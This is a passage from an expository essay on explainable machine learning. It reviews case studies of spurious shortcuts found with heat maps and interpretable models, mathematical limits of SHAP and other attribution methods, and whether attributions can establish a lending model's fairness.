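The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, but Caruana and colleagues report no test of this. Removing the asthma feature, or retraining without asthmatic patients, could have dealt with that one fault. The researchers rejected the networks anyway, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. They might, for example, have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had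 also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct the weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate kind of interpretable model. It has the form

log odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve and heat map, and delete or redraw any that seem wrong. The model's AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they left the question for further investigation.

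This case supports interpretable models much more than post-hoc explanations. The researchers inferred what the neural networks had probably learned by reading a different model trained on the same data, not by explaining the networks themselves. That approach can miss some of what a network has learned. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk on the case, the network from the 1990s had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody realised this at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about either.

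### The copyright tag on horse photographs

The horse case does involve post-hoc explanation. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches and applies a linear rule to the summary. The network was much better overall, but the two scored almost the same on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

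Bach and colleagues wanted to know how much each classifier relied on the background of a picture. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that starts with the model's output and passes it back through the layers. Each unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the next layer and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. In other words, each unit hands its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. At the end every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output.

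For one photograph of a horse, the network's heat map covered the animal, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated in the bottom-left corner, where a close look revealed a copyright tag. The classifier's average heat map over many horse photographs had the same bright corner. The researchers had been curious about backgrounds in general, but nobody had suspected the tag, and the classifier's test score gave no sign of the problem.

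Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), largely the same team, followed this up in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, in both the training and the test data. When they removed the tag from an image, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, but the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

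These edits make the case unusually convincing because they show that the tag changed the classifier's answer and wasn't just a bright spot on a heat map. The same article also gives a clear example of explanations failing to reveal a defect. The researchers inspected the neural network's heat maps by hand for all 20 categories in the collection and found nothing like the tag. They noticed the problem in the aeroplane category only later, using a program they wrote to group similar heat maps. They had made photographs square by repeating the border pixels as padding. Aeroplane photographs usually got plain blue padding, which the network had learned to use as a clue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

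So experts had looked at heat maps from a defective model and missed the defect. The facial-expression company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews also had difficulty spotting patterns across many heat maps.

### Snow behind the wolves

The husky classifier is probably the most famous of these examples, and its fault was deliberate. Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a Google image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers therefore knew about the fault before they computed any explanation, and wanted to test whether other people could discover it.

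The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches that most influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

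| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, and the two mistakes shown were the ones that revealed the fault. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow without help. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from having longer to think. The students also never saw explanations of a classifier that worked properly, so we can't tell from the study how often LIME would have made them suspicious without good reason.

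*LIMEtree* (2020) questions LIME's evidence about the snow, because LIME often covers a patch with its average colour, which for snow is an off-white that still looks like snow. Covering the snow may therefore change the model's output less than removing it would, and covering it in black can give a different explanation. This is a good reason to distrust a single LIME picture. But the model in *LIMEtree* chose among many breeds of dog, so it was probably not the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built. They also had the 60 further photographs as evidence that their classifier relied on snow.

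Later authors have sometimes left out that the classifier's fault was intentional. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention the classifier alongside their horse classifier as another example of a model learning an artefact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, write that LIME showed an image network's reliance on snow, without mentioning that this was deliberate. A reader could easily think that LIME had uncovered an unintended fault.

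Ribeiro and colleagues' article describes a fault that nobody planted. They trained a classifier on a well-known collection of posts from online discussion groups to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

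To check how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier's accuracy on them was 57.3%, against 50% for guessing. A second version, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, scored 69.0% on the web pages but did worse than the first on held-out messages, at 88.6%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. This is better evidence for debugging than the husky example, because the fault arose naturally and data from another source confirmed it.

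### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to doubt these results before computing any explanation, because the groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. Any difference between the sources could help a model guess the label.

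DeGrave and colleagues trained similar models on similar data. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection assembled largely from figures in scientific articles, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones.

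The poor test result came first, and the explanations helped account for it. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulder area. The researchers also trained a network to make negative images resemble positive ones. It changed the lungs, but it often changed the side markers and borders too.

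The researchers then tested two of these suspicions. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive ones, also raised the odds far more than moving most random patches did.

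The explanations gave the researchers specific features to test, which the drop in performance alone could not. DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at a new hospital isn't enough, because some shortcuts work there too. If men test positive more often than women at both hospitals, a model that recognises a patient's sex will have an advantage at both. This is a good argument for looking beyond accuracy, but their evidence that networks can recognise sex at a new hospital didn't depend on explanations. They trained networks to recognise sex and tested them there.

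Other researchers have looked for shortcuts in this kind of data without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one shortcut. If such a model can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. A saliency map would probably be a poor way to find such differences, since sharpness has no particular location in an image.

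### What the cases can and cannot establish

These cases show that people can find real defects by looking at explanations or interpretable models, including defects that held-out testing misses. The horse tag alone is enough to show this. The cases also suggest that an explanation is most convincing when it leads to a test that could have proved it wrong, such as editing an image.

The cases can't show how often explanations expose defects, because researchers have little reason to write an article about heat maps that revealed nothing. Five published discoveries could be five of the six defects that were there to find, or five of five hundred. Explanations missed the padding on the aeroplane photographs, which is known only because another method caught it later.

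False alarms are even harder to detect. If a heat map makes a harmless feature look suspicious, a developer may remove the feature and never learn that it was harmless. Caruana and colleagues could not tell from the curve whether the pneumonia model's term for chest pain was a dangerous artefact, like the one for asthma, or reflected something true about those patients.

All four main studies had authors who had helped develop the explanation method or interpretable model they used, so they knew how to read its output and had an interest in showing that it worked. An ordinary engineer might do worse with the same tools.

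None of the faulty models in these studies was making decisions about real people, either. The pneumonia networks were never used on patients, and the others were research models. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence practical work and that people often produce and then discard them. This is hard to reconcile with their own survey, in which most respondents said explanations had helped, although 38.2% also reported difficulty fitting them into their workflows.

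Case reports also do not show whether an explanation was the best way to find the defect. Researchers exposed racial bias in a US health-care algorithm, for example, by comparing its scores with patients' health. Experiments with planted defects can measure misses and false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues note that the results of controlled studies conflict with the optimism the famous cases inspired.

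## Mathematical limits on finding defects from explanations

Case reports do not show how often explanations miss a defect. Mathematicians can approach this question by defining a model and working out exactly what an explanation method returns for it. If two models behave differently but get the same explanation, nobody can use that explanation to tell them apart.

### Averages that hide an effect

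In the model f = x₁ × x₂, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal chance, the partial dependence of x₁ is the average of x₂ when x₁ is 1 and the average of −x₂ when x₁ is −1. Both averages are 0, so the plot is flat, yet flipping x₁ always changes the output by 2. A developer could wrongly conclude from the plot that the model ignores x₁.

The same thing happens with fitted models. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose steeply with one feature when a second feature was positive and fell equally steeply when the second was negative. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on these cases, and its partial dependence plot for the first feature was nearly flat. To fix this, they drew a separate curve for each case instead of the average, and the new plot showed some curves rising and others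 falling.

They also tried this on house prices in Boston. The average curve for the age of an area's homes was mostly flat, but predicted prices rose with age in some areas and fell in others. Colouring the lines by number of rooms suggested that this difference was related to home size, as predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms and fall where they had fewer.

Other methods do detect the effect in the product model. Shuffling x₁ reverses the output half the time, so permutation importance is high, and SHAP gives each feature 0.5 at the input (1, 1). Using several methods therefore helps here, but it helps less when features are correlated, because correlation affects permutation importance, partial dependence and the usual version of SHAP in a similar way.

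### Correlated features

All three methods can run a model on inputs that never occur. For example, if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values makes it predict for pregnant men (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, *Please Stop Permuting Features*). *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children.

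Hooker and Mentch measured how much correlation between features distorts permutation importance, using a simulation with ten features where the outcome was a weighted sum with known weights. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and another had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every kind of model tested. They then gave two of the five equal features a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance now ranked those two above the other three, and often above the feature with the larger weight. For linear models, the ranking stayed correct.

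This problem arises only when features are correlated and the model is flexible. Shuffling then creates inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions for them may not follow the pattern it learned elsewhere. In a smaller simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features, but far from the training data the random forest's predictions also varied with the irrelevant one, which made it look important. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that the importance score of an irrelevant but correlated feature does not shrink to zero as the test set grows.

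Much weaker correlations can also distort feature rankings. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) describe 500 simulations, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The typical correlation between two features was about 0.2, though a few pairs were more strongly correlated. They fitted four kinds of model and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to each. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With independent features the coefficient was close to 1. With correlated features its median usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the coefficient was negative.

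These simulations test explanations against the formula that generated the data, but someone looking for a defect wants to know about the model. When features are correlated, a model can predict well while weighting them differently from the true formula, and a faithful explanation should then differ from the formula too. This may account for some of the mismatch that Cickovic and Serafino found.

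The same distinction affects what counts as a false alarm. If a random forest responds to an irrelevant feature only on strange inputs, a high score for that feature is faithful to the model but may never matter in practice. The pregnancy model, for example, will not be used on pregnant men. But a combination that is missing from the training data may turn up later. In the watermark example, the training data may contain few healthy patients with watermarks, while another hospital may have many. A developer looking for spurious features needs to know how the model treats such patients.

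The usual fix is conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases whose other features are similar. This avoids most of the strange inputs, but it can hide a defect. Suppose a model outputs 1 for an X-ray with a watermark and 0 for one without. The watermark appears on every X-ray from one hospital, which supplied half the data, and on no others. The data also record the hospital, but the model ignores it. Shuffling watermarks among X-rays from the same hospital changes nothing, so the watermark gets an importance of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

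Conditional SHAP has a different problem with this model. For a watermarked X-ray, the output is 0.5 above average, and conditional SHAP attributes 0.25 of this to the watermark and 0.25 to the hospital. Marginal SHAP correctly attributes all 0.5 to the watermark.

Less extreme correlations produce milder versions of the same error. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. Borgonovo and colleagues shuffle in a more refined way that keeps the new inputs within the range of the real ones, but their method also measures only the information that a feature doesn't share with the others. This is the wrong quantity for a developer checking whether a model uses a watermark, though it may be what a scientist studying the outcome wants.

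Correlation between features also makes importance rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining a model with a different random seed could change how some features rank. They prove that when features are strongly correlated, no method can rank all of them, describe each model faithfully and also give the same ranking after every retraining. This is because two training runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on the features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them.

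One recommendation is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and to report ties. The average gives a more stable picture of which features models trained on the data tend to use. It is less helpful for debugging, because a company deploys only one model, and that model may rely on a watermark even if most of the others do not.

### Two models with the same attribution

Attribution can be unreliable even when no features are correlated, for example in a model with only one feature.

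Suppose the feature x can take any value from −1 to 1, and the developer wants to explain the prediction at x = 0.1. The baseline is uniform, so every value in the range is equally likely. Because the model has only one feature, SHAP's attribution is the output at 0.1 minus the average output over this baseline.

The first model, the flat model, outputs 0 everywhere, so its attribution is 0. The sloped model outputs t − 0.1 for t between −0.1 and 0.3, and 0 elsewhere. Its output at 0.1 and its average output are both 0, because the negative outputs to the left of 0.1 cancel the positive ones to the right. Its attribution is therefore also 0, although raising the feature from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its output by 0.1, while the flat model's output never changes.

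The example doesn't depend on the sloped model's jumps at −0.1 and 0.3. Ramps can replace them, one falling from 0 at −0.2 to −0.2 at −0.1, and the other from 0.2 at 0.3 to 0 at 0.4. The areas under the two ramps cancel, so the average is still 0. A neural network with four hidden units can compute this function exactly. Integrated Gradients, averaged over the same baseline, also gives the function an attribution of 0.

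Changing the models far from 0.1 can change the attributions without affecting how the models behave near 0.1. The table shows the effect of adding or subtracting 0.4 for values above 0.5, which make up a quarter of the range.

| Model | Output at 0.1 | Average output | SHAP value | Effect of slightly raising x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Sloped | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |
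| Flat, minus 0.4 above 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | None |
| Sloped, plus 0.4 above 0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | Output rises |

A feature can therefore have a positive attribution but no local effect, or a negative attribution even though it raises the output. The SHAP values are correct in every row. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, and this comparison doesn't determine how the output changes when the feature changes a little.

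### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general theorem, which they first posted in December 2022. It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.

Linearity concerns models that are sums of simpler ones, and the proof uses sums of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, in which each feature has its own function. A linear method gives each feature the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model, so anyone can build a misleading model one feature at a time and add the pieces together. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP.

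The theorem assumes that the possible models include functions that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. It also assumes that the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood the developer is asking about, because otherwise there would be nowhere to make the compensating changes.

Now suppose a developer has a rule for turning attributions into a verdict on whether a model responds to a feature near some input. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of saying "yes" when the model does respond, and specificity is its chance of saying "no" when it doesn't. Both are for the worst case, meaning the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

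specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This is because the flat and sloped models have the same attribution, so the rule must return "yes" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity can't exceed p because of the sloped model, and its specificity can't exceed 1 − p because of the flat one.

Someone who ignored the attributions and said "yes" at random 90% of the time would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination. If a rule is sure to catch at least 90% of responsive models, there are unresponsive models that it will clear at most 10% of the time.

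Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to identifying spurious features and to recourse, which means telling people how to change an unfavourable decision. The first application matters more for debugging. Neither a zero nor a large attribution for a watermark establishes whether removing the watermark would change the model's output.

Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The gradient at 0.1 is 0 for the flat model and 1 for the sloped one, which distinguishes the two. But adding a wave of height 0.001 to a model can make the gradient at a given input almost anything if the wave is rapid enough, while hardly changing any prediction.

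### Worst cases and trained models

One objection is that a theorem about the worst possible model is weak evidence about the models people actually train. Nobody builds a network to have a small slope in just the right place, and engineers accept many tools that have no worst-case guarantee.

Ordinary models can also produce misleading attributions. Consider f(t) = t², with the feature again uniform from −1 to 1. Many real risks have this U shape because very low and very high values are both dangerous. The average output is 1/3, so at t = 0.3 the attribution is 0.09 − 0.33 = −0.24, although raising the feature raises the output. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 0 and 0.58 and between −1 and −0.58, which is half of all inputs. For this curve, the sign of the attribution therefore predicts the direction of the effect no better than a coin toss.

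Bilodeau and colleagues provided more direct evidence by testing whether attributions correctly described how trained networks behave near an example. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as badly as random guessing. On tabular data, where the features are columns such as age or income, gradients and LIME did better.

That pattern makes sense because gradients and LIME are designed to describe behaviour near the input, which is what these experiments measured. The experiments show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this task on ordinary networks, but they give no reason to distrust every explanation method equally.

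The objection is stronger when a developer knows that a model is simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth. A tree with a maximum depth of K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, which limits how much its behaviour can vary between inputs. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the rate at which the gradient can change has a known limit.

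Explaining more predictions doesn't solve the problem for complex models. Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative in their sense, any finite number of them is too, because a sufficiently flexible model can do anything between the inputs examined. Their standard is demanding because it concerns what a person can rule out with certainty. They leave open what many explanations might make probable.

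Counterfactuals are a partial exception. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision, it shows that the model makes the same decision for every closer input as for the original. But the programs in use look for a close input without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds that SHAP's known problems persist for Lipschitz continuous models, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and even for models that are differentiable arbitrarily many times. The sloped model with ramps is Lipschitz continuous because its slope is never steeper than 2.

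### The case for imperfect explanations

Christoph Molnar, who writes textbooks on interpretable machine learning, thinks critics often expect too much of explanation methods. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he recalls getting an electric shock after putting a spoon in a toaster, and says he still thinks toasters are worth having. An example of a method misleading someone doesn't show that the method does more harm than good.

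Molnar also gives some positive reasons. In his experience, permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP usually give a coherent picture of a model. Even when features are correlated, partial dependence plots usually look much like plots designed for correlated features. Plotting the SHAP values of a linear or additive model for many inputs reproduces the model's own lines and curves.

Agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all run the model on similar artificial inputs and so can be wrong in the same way. Molnar admits that his experiences are anecdotal and that measuring whether explanations do more good than harm would require a representative sample of their uses, which nobody has.

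His point about plotting SHAP values is stronger, and it applies to the flat and sloped models. A single SHAP value at 0.1 doesn't distinguish them. The sloped model's average output is 0, so its SHAP value at any t equals its output there, and a plot over the whole range would show the slope. In the version with jumps, the slope covers a fifth of the range, so ten inputs chosen at random would have about an 89% chance of including at least one from that part. The theorem of Günther and colleagues still holds, because a much narrower slope could go undetected, but features that narrow are harder to hit by chance and affect fewer people.

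Günther and colleagues similarly think that explanations can be useful for debugging code and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion may not matter much, but that people need more reliable information in legal or safety-critical settings. A developer who follows a false lead may lose only an afternoon, but dismissing a real defect because its attribution was small could do much more harm. It is therefore more reasonable to investigate an explanation that suggests a defect than to be reassured by one that does not.

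### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then running it repeatedly on inputs chosen to find out. A developer can't tell from the SHAP value at 0.1 whether a feature affects the output near that point, but can find out by running the model with the feature set to 0 and then to 0.2. The flat model outputs 0 both times, while the sloped model outputs −0.1 and 0.1.

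For a less convenient model, the developer could test random nearby values. Suppose 5% of these values would change the output enough to matter. The chance that n random queries miss all of them is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 59 queries. Approximating SHAP values also requires running the model many times, so the direct method needn't take more computation. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, once someone has defined the task, repeated queries can do better than many attribution methods that are more complex. Cickovic and Serafino also suggest studying how outputs respond to structured "what if" changes in the inputs.

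If a developer varies a feature's value and the output changes, the model responds to that feature at that input. If the output doesn't change, the developer may have tried too few values. Unlike with an attribution, though, the developer can calculate the risk of having missed a value that changes the output, given an assumption about how common such values are.

This is a form of outcome test. Like shuffling, changing one feature of a person or an X-ray can create an impossible input. A model may also respond only when two features change together, and 50 features make 1,225 pairs to test. The main difficulty is that the developer has to choose what to change, which is easy for a lending model with two features and much harder for a model that takes photographs with thousands of pixels. Bach and colleagues had no reason to try removing a copyright tag from pictures of horses until they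 saw a heat map that highlighted the corner containing it.

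## Whether attributions can show that a model is fair

An attribution can describe a model exactly without showing whether it is fair. The lending example illustrates this well because its SHAP values are exact and anyone can check them against the formula.

### A protected attribute with no influence

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) uses the attribution of a protected attribute as a measure of fairness. It treats demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for that attribute, and a SHAP value whose average size is well above zero as a violation.

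The lender would pass this test, because the marginal version of SHAP assigns group membership a value of zero for every applicant. Yet the lender approves 80% of group A and 30% of group B. The SHAP value for group membership depends on whether the score changes when only group membership changes. Demographic parity also depends on how group membership is related to the features the model does use.

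Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, found the same thing with real data. They trained a model on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in its predictions was 0.193. When they retrained the model so that its output no longer depended on sex, the gap was still 0.184, and more than 98% of the predictions stayed the same, because the new model relied more on marital status and family relationship.

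The conditional version of SHAP does respond to proxies but, as in the watermark example, it can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose an analyst adds group to the lender's inputs and the formula still ignores it. If the postcode is not yet known, learning that an applicant belongs to group A raises the expected score by 0.1, because group A has more favoured postcodes. If the postcode is already known, learning the group changes nothing. SHAP averages these two effects, so group receives +0.05 for everyone in group A and, by the same reasoning, −0.05 for everyone in group B. A reader could wrongly conclude from these values that the lender uses group directly.

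Explanation software has not always helped people look for proxies. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) examined four ways of explaining models trained on the COMPAS data, including LIME and the coefficients of a logistic regression. None had a feature for studying the effect of an attribute the user had marked as sensitive. Alikhademi and colleagues warn that someone reading the coefficients could easily overlook a proxy.

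### Attributions leave out what happened afterwards

The lender violates demographic parity, but whether it violates other fairness measures depends on who would have repaid. Suppose everyone with a favoured postcode repays and everyone else defaults. The lender then makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equal error rates and predictive parity. The approval rates differ because group A has a higher base rate, meaning that a larger share of its members repay.

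Suppose instead that postcode has nothing to do with repayment. The lender approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay and only 30% of those in group B, so the error rates are very unequal. The SHAP values are the same in both cases because they depend on the inputs and the formula, not on whether borrowers repay. Someone who saw only the attributions could not tell a perfect predictor from a useless one that rejects most of group B.

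Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes, and their records may not show where. A lender that has always refused people from certain postcodes has no record of whether they would have repaid.

### Similar approval rates from unequal rules

The lender could reduce the disparity by also approving members of group B who have a steady income but no favoured postcode. They make up 35% of group B, so its approval rate would rise from 30% to 65%, or from 0.38 to 0.81 of group A's rate. The new policy would just pass the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators have long used, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

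| Steady income | Postcode | Decision for group A | Decision for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | refuse | approve |
| 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | approve | approve |

But the lender now uses group membership. Two applicants with steady jobs and unfavoured postcodes get different decisions only because they belong to different groups. This may count as disparate treatment, even though the new policy is meant to help the group that the old one disadvantaged.

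SHAP may or may not reveal this, depending on whether the analyst explains the scores or the decisions. If the lender kept its formula but lowered the cut-off for group B from 0.6 to 0.5, every score would stay the same, so a SHAP analysis of the scores would still give the group feature a value of zero. A SHAP analysis of the decisions, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, would give the feature different values in the two groups. For the applicants with steady jobs and unfavoured postcodes, it would be about −0.33 in group A and +0.24 in group B.

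Attribution provides useful evidence about fairness here, but a regulator who can run the model could get that evidence more directly by testing paired applications, as with the lottery.

Training a model to satisfy a fairness measure can produce a similar policy without anyone designing it. Begley and colleagues adjusted their census model until it came close to demographic parity. The effect of sex and family relationship then almost exactly offset that of marital status and other features. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that a model can therefore satisfy the standard measures of outcomes while reasoning differently about different groups, and that post-hoc explanations can't certify that the reasoning is fair.

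The ratio of 0.81 is less informative if group B is small. If 13 of 20 applicants from group B are approved, the ratio is 0.81, but one more refusal would lower it to 0.75 and the lender would fail the four-fifths rule. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends statistical tests that account for each group's size, and wants auditors to recognise when a group is too small to support any conclusion.

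### Choosing a fairness measure

US law on the lender's two policies changed in 2026. Regulation B had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed the test effective 21 July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* reports that the CFPB did so on the grounds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not allow such tests. The NCLC, a consumer-law group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted the test for 50 years.

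The original postcode policy is therefore easier to defend under federal credit law than it was at the start of 2026, but not for every loan or in every state. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and that the change doesn't affect state laws. The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and many car loans.

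The policy of approving group B on easier terms may have become harder to defend. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that the new rule also prohibits or restricts special-purpose credit programmes that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The law could change again. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations challenged the new rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026.

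The lender's formula and its SHAP values stayed the same throughout. No attribution could have shown whether the policy was lawful, because that depended on the date, the kind of loan and the state.

It is no easier to tell from an attribution which kind of unfairness is morally worse. One person may object most to a policy that keeps most of group B from borrowing, and another to a policy that treats two otherwise identical applicants differently. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) accept that choosing among conflicting fairness measures depends on ethical values.

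People who agree on a fairness measure can still disagree about how to satisfy it. A study by Anderson and Visweswaran included a neural network that predicted urinary tract infections in young children. They retrained it to bring its error rates for Black and non-Black children closer together. The original network detected 53% of infections, and the retrained one detected 1.4%. A model that misses nearly every infection in both groups will have similar error rates for each, but doctors would not consider it an improvement.

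Across the three datasets, enforcing equal error rates also sometimes changed which features SHAP ranked as most important, and in some cases the changes differed by race. An auditor therefore cannot expect a fair model to have any particular ranking.

### Locating a disparity

Attributions are more useful once someone has chosen a fairness measure and found a disparity, because they can then help show which features the disparity comes from.

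The average score is 0.67 in group A and 0.47 in group B, a gap of 0.2. The average SHAP value for postcode is +0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B, so postcode accounts for the whole gap. The average value for income is zero in both groups. A lender that wanted to narrow the gap would learn that it should reconsider postcode and that dropping income from the formula would not help.

Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, proposed this kind of decomposition in 2020. Because each person's SHAP values add up to the distance from the average score, the gap between two groups is

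average score in A − average score in B = Σ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B)

where φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i and the sum covers all features.

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a guide that comes with the SHAP software, tests the method on 10,000 simulated borrowers, with men and women equally likely to default. The model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit enquiries and late payments. When the simulation understates women's incomes by up to 30,000, the model predicts a higher risk for women, and the decomposition correctly attributes the difference to reported income.

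A harder test has two errors that cancel out. Women's job histories look worse than they are, and some of their defaults go unrecorded. The model also has a new feature, a score for purchases from a particular brand, which is correlated with sex. The average predictions for men and women show no measurable gap, but the decomposition shows two large gaps in opposite directions, one from job history and one from the brand score. If a woman doesn't buy that brand, the error in her job history lowers her credit score and nothing offsets it.

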